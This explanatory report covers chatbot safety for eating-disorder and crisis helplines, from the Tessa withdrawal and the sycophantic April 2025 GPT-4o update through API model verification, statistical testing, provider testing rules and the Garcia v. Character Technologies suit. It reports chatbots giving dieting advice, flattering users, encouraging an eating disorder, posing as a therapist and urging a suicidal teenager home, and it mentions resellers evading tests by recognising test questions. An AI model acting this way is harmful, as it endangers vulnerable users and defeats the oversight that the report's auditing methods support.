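University researchers wrote Tessa's script, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based chatbot, in which people write all the replies in advance and the software chooses among them. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight sessions on subjects such as body image, the media and exercise.

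Scripted replies can also do harm. The researchers read Tessa's conversations with 2,409 users and found that it had praised the "great qualities" of someone who had just listed reasons for self-hatred. It also congratulated a user whose goal for healthy eating was not to eat. The researchers rewrote such lines, and from March 2020 they found only minor errors. Seven people did the reading in at most 60 hours over six months. During this work, a new reminder message accidentally stopped users from opting out, so the researchers recommend regular review even of a finished chatbot.

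Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.

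| Outcome, Tessa compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Lower (*d* = 0.20) | Lower (*d* = 0.19) |
| Overall symptoms of eating disorders | Lower (*d* = 0.29) | No significant difference |
| Belief in thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

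These are good results for a cheap automated course. But Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who advised NEDA on research, told MDedge that a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Tessa works better than other kinds of help. The course was meant to prevent eating disorders in women aged 18 to 30, so the trial provides little evidence about how Tessa would affect people who would have phoned the helpline, who might already have an eating disorder.

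### Answers that nobody had written

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, calls an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies that no researcher had written or read. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws says the feature drew only on authoritative sources and added disclaimers to its answers.

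Sharon Maxwell, a consultant whose eating disorder began in childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon gave her a weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes her as saying that this might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on losing weight reinforces the disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

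Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% in the previous week, that some visitors were trying to trick the chatbot, and that it had gone off message in only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages. That is about 25 messages. However, Maxwell's opening question was one any visitor might ask. A fault this rare is hard to find by testing. If one reply in a thousand is bad, a tester has to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. But at the pace of Chan's reviewers, someone could have read all 25,000 messages in about 12 hours.

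### Who knew about the upgrade

NEDA, Cass and the researchers gave Michigan Public and The Wall Street Journal different accounts of the upgrade and of earlier complaints.

| Event | NEDA | Cass | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI added in 2022 | Cass did not tell or consult NEDA, which would have refused | NEDA's contract covered the change | In May 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft still described Tessa as rule-based |
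| Advice on "healthy" snacks, October 2022 | Passed on the complaint | The text was in the script and had nothing to do with generative AI | Their team did not write it |
| Another unsuitable answer, early 2023 | Does not know which incident Cass means | The new feature produced it, NEDA reported it, and Cass dealt with it at once | No comment reported |
| Dieting advice, May 2023 | The advice broke NEDA's policy | The chatbot also recommended consulting a healthcare provider | AI is not ready for these users |

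NEDA and Cass could both be right about the upgrade. A contract may let a vendor upgrade its software without announcing each upgrade, and Rauws is not quoted as saying that Cass told NEDA about this one. That same month, Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's development, told a reporter that Tessa "can't go off the rails". Her statement supports NEDA's account, because she should have been among the first to know about the upgrade.

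The incident in early 2023 counts somewhat against NEDA. If Rauws remembers it correctly, the charity had seen an unscripted answer and could have asked where it came from. It had also known since October that Tessa could give poor advice on food. Cass provided the service for free, so NEDA had no fee to withhold, but it could have removed the chatbot from its website at any time, as it eventually did.

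### How the evidence stopped applying

NEDA lost its evidence in four steps, and nobody had to lie at any of them:

1. The trial tested a chatbot that could send only prewritten replies.
2. NEDA put it on its website on the strength of that trial.
3. Cass changed how the chatbot produced some of its answers.
4. The name stayed the same, so NEDA, the researchers and the public went on treating the trial as evidence about a chatbot that it had not tested.

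In its withdrawal statement, quoted in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA blamed "the current version" of Tessa. Before that week, few people outside Cass probably knew that there was more than one version. The confusion persisted two years later in the commentary *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, which treats the case as proof that a chatbot can fail despite validation in randomised trials, although the trial had validated a different version.

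The upgrade may not explain everything that went wrong. If Rauws is right, the snack advice was already in the script, although perhaps not in the script that the researchers tested. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) also disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. But that algorithm only selected among prewritten replies, so it could not have composed a diet plan. The paper is more convincing when it warns that nobody can assume a chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade.

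### Moving names and fixed snapshots

A helpline bot built on an API model can change in the same way, with one more company involved. The vendor's software includes a model name in every request, and the provider decides which version of the model that name refers to. Some names are fixed to a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, while others are redirected to newer versions. Until February 2026, OpenAI offered API customers the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which referred to whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. If a vendor used that name, the model behind its bot could change overnight without the vendor changing any code.

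A model name without a date may still refer to one fixed snapshot. The vendor should check the provider's documentation to see whether the name can switch to another snapshot, and what happens to the name when its current snapshot retires. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asks on OpenAI's forum whether "gpt-5-mini" will still work after its August 2025 snapshot retires. It won't, because OpenAI is retiring both the name and the snapshot on 11 December 2026.

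Resellers can change a model too. If a provider retires a model at short notice, the data company Databricks may temporarily redirect requests for it to a similar one, to give its customers the full notice period it promised. This helps most apps, but for a helpline it means that an untested model answers under the old name, as happened with Tessa.

Fixed snapshots eventually close as well, and requests to them then fail. The minimum notice varies a great deal:

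| Company and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access | 14 days |

OpenAI can give less notice for safety or legal compliance. On 14 October 2026 it announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would close on 14 January. That is three months' notice instead of six, and its list of retirements gives no reason. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. This helps with planning, but the final notice can still be short. On 23 November Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January, 60 days later and over the Christmas period. Amazon's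 and Google's cloud services may set other dates for the same Claude models.

Companies that have trained their own version of an OpenAI model lose more when OpenAI retires the original, because their version is shut down with it. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can no longer train new versions through OpenAI's self-service platform. A charity that had adapted GPT-4o to its counsellors' style would have to start again with another method or supplier.

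### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented bad model update was to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made several major updates to the model there since launching it in May 2024, all under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released another, which made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT gave it.

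OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the problem because none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were favourable. The company now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to let such concerns block a release.

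By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, so a helpline that reviewed its transcripts once a month, as Chan's team did, could have noticed only after it was over. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

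OpenAI's account covers only GPT-4o in ChatGPT and does not mention API customers. Apps that requested a dated snapshot from 2024 should have been unaffected, since those weights were older than the update. Apps that used chatgpt-4o-latest probably received the flattering model, because that name pointed to the model ChatGPT was using. They would not have received Sunday's quick fix, which was in ChatGPT's system prompt.

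### When to leave a snapshot

The events of April 2025 are a good reason to use fixed snapshots, but apps that do so miss later improvements. An app on the August snapshot of GPT-5, for example, does not benefit from OpenAI's October 2025 retraining to improve responses to distress. Staying on GPT-4o is riskier still. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

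A helpline should retest a new model before switching to it, but quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the imaginary helpline with 1,000 crisis users a week has a model that answers 4% of them badly. If the new model would fail 10%, switching without a test would mean 60 more bad answers a week until someone noticed, which took months in Tessa's case. If it would fail only 2%, each week of delay would mean 20 more bad answers, or 80 over a four-week retest. A charity that puts off the switch for a year because the old model is familiar is probably harming people.

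The replacement model may also differ in ways that a safety test doesn't measure. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users attached to it found its successor colder, partly because of the successor's stronger guardrails. People who contact a helpline once won't notice such a change, but people who talk to a companion app every evening will, so the app's developer should warn them beforehand.

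A charity can avoid being forced to retire a model by running downloaded weights on its own servers, but it must then correct every fault itself. It can also use only prewritten replies. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot that organisations in both countries have deployed. JEM's replies should stay the same until someone edits them, but Tessa's users could have expected that too, so the contract with the vendor still matters.

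### What a helpline can demand

Most helplines buy a finished chatbot and have no account with the model's provider. Anthropic and OpenAI email their own customers about retirements, so the email goes to the vendor and the charity may never see it. It can ask the vendor for the following terms:

1. The vendor names the exact model snapshot in use and keeps a dated record of changes to the model, system prompt, scripts and classifiers.
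2. It makes no planned change to how the chatbot produces its answers without 30 days' notice and the helpline's written consent.
3. It may make an urgent safety fix at once, but must report it within a day.
4. It runs the old and new versions on the same test conversations and gives the helpline both sets of replies.
5. It can restore the previous version while that remains available, and can replace the chatbot with a page of phone numbers within minutes.

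Thirty days' notice is realistic even for a bot on Claude, because Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, which leaves the vendor a month for its own tests. The consent clause would have mattered most to NEDA, because Cass would have had to ask Thompson before the upgrade, and she says she would have refused. A charity that pays nothing may struggle to get all five terms, but it can insist on the first and the last, which cost the vendor very little.

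Requiring a new randomised trial for every version would be unreasonable, because Tessa's trial followed participants for six months and Anthropic can retire a Claude model on 60 days' notice. A retest need only check that the new version is not more dangerous than the old one. It should include every conversation that has led to a complaint, some long conversations, and ordinary questions like Maxwell's. If clinicians read 300 replies and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such replies are bad. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 replies, so software would have to check most of them.

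After that, the helpline could send a small share of its conversations to the new version while counsellors read along, and have them keep reading a sample every week. NEDA had people who could have done this, since Vice reported that it asked its helpline volunteers to stop their one-to-one conversations and test Tessa instead. One volunteer who tried the chatbot that spring told WHYY that it gave her links unrelated to her questions.

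The vendor should keep the test conversations and system prompts in its own files, because providers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its testing dashboard and its prompt storage service. These terms also depend on the vendor knowing about a change. If a provider alters a model without announcing it, the vendor cannot warn the helpline, which can learn of the change only from the chatbot's answers.

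## Checking a model through an API: what a deployer can verify

A deployer with only API access can send messages and read the replies. It may want to use those replies to check whether the provider is running the promised model, whether that model behaves safely in the deployer's own app, and whether it will still do so next month. Each question needs its own test, because the promised model can mishandle a suicidal user whom a cheaper copy, falsely sold as that model, may handle well.

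### Is it the promised model?

Asking the model for its name is the simplest check, but the answer is unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that open-weight models could name their family and developer but rarely their size or exact version. A one-line system prompt saying the model was Meta's Llama usually changed the answer, so a parent can't identify the model in a teddy bear by asking the toy.

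Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a better check. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it gives many different replies to one prompt. If the API runs the promised model, its replies should differ from a trusted copy's replies no more than the trusted copy's replies differ from one another. The test has four steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as requests to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collect around ten replies to each from the trusted copy and ten from the API.
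2. Compare the replies to each prompt in pairs. The similarity of a pair is the number of positions at which both replies have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. Add the average similarity within the trusted copy's replies to the average similarity within the API's replies, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups.
4. Mix all the replies, split them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation, about a thousand times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two models probably differ.

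Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, while two from different sources match at only 9. The third step then gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For two copies of the same model, the result should be close to zero.

In simulations with 250 replies from each side, the test detected altered models in a median of 77% of trials. Some of these models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) that nine companies offered in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though that is a different model. Together.ai's endpoints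 all passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company.

The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which seriously limits its use for most deployers. Anyone can download Llama, but Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. A deployer can compare a reseller's Claude with Anthropic's own API, or today's replies with last month's. Neither comparison shows that Anthropic's API was running the right model.

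### Mixed models, resellers and bugs

A dishonest company could defeat the test by substituting another model for only some replies. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's replies with those of a quantised version, the test detected the swap no more often than it raised false alarms. On smaller models, it rarely detected quantisation even when every reply came from the quantised version, a much poorer result than Gao and colleagues reported. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

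A large provider has little reason to take this risk with its own API, but some resellers evidently do. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often cheaply or in countries the provider doesn't serve. They tested 24 endpoints at three popular services. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model by its answers to questions designed for that purpose, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions through Google's API but only about 37% through the three services. The services' scores for harmful replies ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

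This kind of fingerprinting gives probabilities, so a failed check doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. But a charity that buys a cheap chatbot may not know that it runs on one of these services. The charity can ask the vendor for a recent invoice from the model's provider or an authorised cloud company, which is easier than running a statistical test.

An honest provider can also serve the right model badly. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs degraded Claude's replies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one of them sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models for days. One bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). On 12 September,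 Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3.

Deployers had requested the correct model by name, and a fixed snapshot would not have protected them. Comparing replies might also have missed the routing bug, because it affected few requests for most of that month. Most of the users who noticed complained that Claude had got worse. A person in crisis who receives a garbled reply is less likely to report it.

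### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A deployer can get stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. Some recent processors can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it. The deployer can then compare this fingerprint with one the provider has published.

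The slowdown from this protection seems bearable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin each reply, a delay of 11 milliseconds. The larger obstacle is that providers have to offer the service and open their serving software to inspection. The deployer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

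The fingerprint would be useful to a helpline even if the weights stayed secret. If it was the same in March as in February, the weights and software had not changed. Tessa's researchers could have used such a signal. But the fingerprint would also match if the software had the same bug in both months, and it would not reveal what the model had learned or how it treats suicidal users.

Alternatively, the provider can use a zero-knowledge proof. It commits to a set of weights and then proves that a particular reply came from them, without revealing the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is too long for someone in crisis to wait, but a provider could send the reply immediately and prove a random sample of replies later. Faster methods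 exist, but they also require the provider's cooperation.

### Will it be the same model next month?

A deployer can monitor a model for changes on its own, and this costs less than identifying the model. A model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded these numbers for the first token of each reply. Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

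The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. The OpenAI result gives deployers on its API some reassurance, at least for the second half of 2025. No company confirmed a change. Of those contacted, two wouldn't share details and two didn't reply. The researchers flagged only very large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

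Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned these probabilities. Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's text output. It relies on finding prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first words. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change to the model's weights can make one of those words stop appearing.

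The researchers monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of the changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. So far the method has been tested only on cheap endpoints, which made the test easy. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the deployer then can't see the first word the model writes.

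Neither method can show whether a change is dangerous. A provider might set off the alarm just by replacing a graphics chip, or add a filter that acts only on messages about suicide without changing the reply to "x". A helpline should therefore also repeat a fixed set of crisis conversations. Suppose it runs 50 a week and raises an alarm when the bot fails three or more. If the bot normally fails 1% of them, the helpline will get a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, the helpline has an 89% chance of noticing in the first week. It would probably not notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would still mean an extra mishandled conversation every week at a helpline with 1,000 crisis users.

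### How many clean tests a helpline needs

A deployer needs far more tests to show that failures are rare in the first place. If a chatbot mishandles a share *p* of conversations, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. A deployer that sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

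Suppose the imaginary helpline has 1,000 crisis conversations a week and will tolerate one mishandled conversation among them. It needs a failure rate below one in 1,000, and about 3,000 flawless tests to show it. If it will tolerate only one a year, the rate must be below one in 52,000, which takes about 156,000 flawless tests. Any failure during testing raises the number:

| Failures seen in testing | Tests needed to show at most one a week | Tests needed to show at most one a year |
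|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 156,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 247,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 327,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 547,000 |

A helpline that plans for exactly 3,000 tests may reject a good chatbot. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the weekly target allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. It would almost certainly pass if the helpline ran 10,500 tests and allowed up to five failures.

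If a clinician needs five minutes to read each conversation, reading 3,000 takes 250 hours, which a charity might manage once. Reading the 156,000 needed for the stricter figure would take one person about seven years, so a small deployer can't establish that figure by hand. It needs software to grade most of the conversations, and the software's errors then affect the result.

### Why 3,000 tests may count for less

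A grader that overlooks failures makes a chatbot seem safer than it is. If it catches only a share *s* of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*s* × *n*). If the grader missed failures at the same rate as the AI judge in the Irvine study, a deployer would need about 3,500 clean results instead of 3,000 to establish the same limit, or about 5,500 if the judge's true miss rate was at the top of its uncertainty range. In a run of 3,000, the judge would also wrongly flag about 840 acceptable replies, which clinicians would then have to check.

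Similar test cases are a bigger problem. Few charities can write 3,000 different conversations, so they might write 100 and have software produce 30 versions of each, changing names and wording. If the chatbot handles one version well, it will probably handle the other 29 well too, so they add little information. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of versions and *r* is how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 1.5%, or 15 mishandled conversations a week.

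The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble what users write. If no test uses a private code, a single image or two languages at once, passing every test is little evidence of how the model will respond to people who do.

Finally, a test result becomes less reliable with every change to the model or the prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic added one line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it.

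A companion app's developer might easily add the same sentence, because long replies cost more and annoy users. The developer would need about 1,800 conversations under each version of the prompt to detect, with reasonable confidence, a fall in the share of good crisis replies from 90% to 87%. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt. A three-person company can't do this every week, but it can save up its changes, except urgent safety fixes, and test them together once a month.

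Real conversations could provide the missing numbers. If the helpline's clinicians read 100 randomly chosen crisis conversations a week, they would have read 3,000 after 30 weeks. These conversations would be better evidence than simulations, but every failure found would already have affected a real person. The provider might also have retired the model by then.

### The self-harm scores that Anthropic publishes

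A deployer may save work by relying on the provider's tests, and Anthropic publishes more of them than a small company could run. In its December 2025 post on wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversation scenarios. The second figure is more useful for choosing a chat app's model. The cheaper Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on single messages (98.7%) but worse in conversations (78%).

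Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. That is sensible for a company that wants to improve its training, but hardly any users talk to the model without a system prompt.

The post also describes a test in which Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health where older models had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%. A similar situation arises when a companion app switches models and sends the new one months of chat history written by the old one. The app's developer should test the new model on those histories as well as on fresh conversations.

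Later scores are hard to compare with these:

| Model | Appropriate in longer conversations | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 56% | No system prompt |
| Opus 4.5 | 86% | No system prompt |
| Opus 4.6 | 82%, later 64% | Second figure with updated graders |
| Mythos Preview | 94% | Updated graders |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | No system prompt |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% | Claude.ai system prompt |

Opus 4.6 has two scores, 18 points apart, probably because Anthropic changed its graders. *Section 8*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the updated graders also checked whether the model referred users to crisis services and how it presented its role as an AI. If the new graders account for the gap, the score fell because Anthropic had raised its standard. A deployer that compared the 86% for Opus 4.5 with the 64% for Opus 4.6 could wrongly conclude that the newer model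 was far worse.

The 34-point difference between the two Fable 5.1 scores matters more, because it comes from the prompt. A wrapper with its own prompt could score anywhere in that range, or below it if its instructions interfere. The system cards for other recent models show the same pattern. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the Claude.ai prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single messages and conversations, compared with the API without a prompt. Anthropic also found some of Opus 5's replies longer and more detailed than desirable in harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make dangerous behaviour less dangerous.

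Newer models aren't always better on single messages either. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, according to its system card. A deployer can use the published scores to choose which models to test, but it still needs to test them with its own prompt. Anthropic could make the scores more useful by publishing each result under several typical prompts, such as a tutor's, a companion's and a helpline's.

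### Fine-tuned models and their cards

Published scores are even less useful to a deployer that fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the safe behaviour. If a company fine-tuned a model on 1,000 cheerful coaching conversations, none of them about suicide, nothing in that training would reward the model for keeping its old response to a crisis.

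Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its output on others that seem unrelated. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code. After a single pass through the data, their test could usually detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. Such a change may be harmless, but Qi and others, cited in Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study of log probabilities, found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the developer doesn't intend it. A deployer should therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new one and repeat all its crisis tests.

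For open-weight models, the main source of information is the model card, a document that developers publish with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. All but two had a card, but only 75% of the cards had anything on safety, and only 21% of the models came with a usage policy. Popular models were no better documented than others. The share with useful safety information is probably well below 75%, because the study searched for keywords, including ordinary words such as "availability".

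Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card. The developer would use it to list the models its own descends from, including any that generated its training data or graded its answers, and to describe how it trained the model to behave safely. A section on crises has boxes for whether the model refuses to explain methods of suicide, responds supportively to people in distress and suggests emergency resources. The card would apply to only one release. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to test it again and replace or update the card.

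This would help a deployer that downloads a model of unknown origin. At present the deployer may be unable to tell whether the model learned its response to suicidal users from people, from another company's chatbot or not at all. But the proposal makes numerical test results optional, on the principle that a model's origins matter more than its benchmark scores. For a helpline this is the wrong priority. A ticked box beside "Provides supportive response to crisis language" could be based on 5 tests or 5,000. The card should at least give the number of tests and failures, the length of the conversations, the system prompt and the grader's error rate.

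The researchers acknowledge that developers, who would fill in the cards themselves, might leave out bad results. They suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host the models. They also want usage policies written into the licences, because most popular models have permissive licences that leave little room for restrictions on use. But such a licence would be as hard to enforce against a therapy app as against a toy that runs on downloaded weights.

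### What the contracts let a deployer test

A deployer's tests may also break the provider's rules. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic forbids customers from jailbreaking its models (deliberately bypassing the safeguards to get harmful output) without permission.

Read literally, OpenAI's rule could cover a helpline that checks its own bot before launch, because OpenAI hasn't asked for the check. That is unlikely to be the intention. OpenAI recommends that developers add safeguards of their own, and until recently it ran a testing dashboard for them. The rule more plausibly concerns people who probe OpenAI's systems for weaknesses uninvited. On that reading, the usual tests would stand as follows:

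| Test | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations as a simulated user in crisis, in the deployer's own app | Allowed by both |
| Send the same harmless prompts every day to detect changes | Allowed by both |
| Ask openly for dangerous information to check that the model refuses | Probably allowed, but the provider's software may flag the account |
| Disguise the same request as fiction or research | Needs Anthropic's permission, and probably OpenAI's |
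| Test another company's app | Needs that company's permission, and perhaps the provider's |

If its contract is unclear about the testing in the fourth row, a deployer may test only open requests and miss the most important weakness. A simple excuse got round much of Ash's special training, and ordinary users think of such excuses without any technical skill.

Providers have good reason for these rules, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing, and the provider can't easily tell from the messages. But Anthropic or OpenAI could make a narrow exception that lets any registered deployer test its own app for failures involving suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, including with disguised requests, as long as the deployer reports serious faults and doesn't publish the dangerous output.

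Until then, a helpline should write to the provider before testing, describe the planned conversations and keep the reply. It should also ask to use a separate, clearly named account. Otherwise the provider might mistake a test for abuse and suspend the account that real callers depend on.

### Shared benchmarks and independent evaluators

No small deployer can run 156,000 conversations, so it makes sense for many to share the work. A public benchmark lets everyone use the same test conversations and compare results. Anthropic has released one such tool, Petri, in which one model plays the user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the transcript. In November 2025, Anthropic's models scored best on Petri's sycophancy test. A deployer choosing between providers should prefer a test that none of them wrote, though Anthropic's having written this one doesn't make the result wrong.

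Public tests also become less useful over time. Developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a dishonest company can recognise the questions, as Cai and colleagues point out. Many benchmarks test the bare model, so their results have the same weakness as Anthropic's scores. A deployer gets the most from the test conversations by running them through its finished app, with its own prompt, history settings and filters switched on.

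Pooling results between companies gives good evidence about the model snapshot they share, but poor evidence about any one app, such as the homework app whose prompt forbids every subject except mathematics. Suppose 50 companies build on the same snapshot and each runs 100 conversations through its own app without a failure. Together they have 5,000 clean tests, so the average failure rate across the 50 apps is probably below 0.06%. But each company still has only 100 tests of its own app, which could fail up to 3% of the time.

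An independent evaluator could avoid several of these problems. It could keep its test conversations secret, have clinicians check the software that grades them, and get the provider's permission once for all its clients. It could also test each app through its user interface, as Common Sense Media did with Claude, so the test would cover the banner and filters as well as the model. For the homework app, a few hundred varied conversations would be enough to reveal a serious fault.

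Deployers would probably have to pay for such tests, which would give the evaluator a reason to please them. The evaluator could reduce this pressure by publishing every result, including failures, with the date, the model snapshot and the number of conversations. It would also need to repeat the tests after each major change. A charity with no budget would need the provider or a public body to pay for that.

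## Garcia v. Character Technologies: who is liable in US courts

If testing misses a fault in a model and a user dies, the family can sue the company that ran the app, the company that supplied the technology, or both. Megan Garcia sued both after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. Character Technologies made Character.AI, the companion app he used, and Garcia alleged that Google supplied the technology behind it. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed nearly all of her claims to proceed.

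### What Garcia alleged

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Its users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. One chatbot Sewell used claimed to be a licensed therapist, but he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were romantic or sexual. Over the following months he became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app.

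In February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked his favourite character what she would say if he came home to her right now. The character replied by urging him to come home, and he took his own life moments later.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to treat this account as true because it was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if proved, could make the defendant liable. The order therefore did not find that either company caused Sewell's death, and the case ended before a jury could hear the evidence.

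### Is a chatbot a product?

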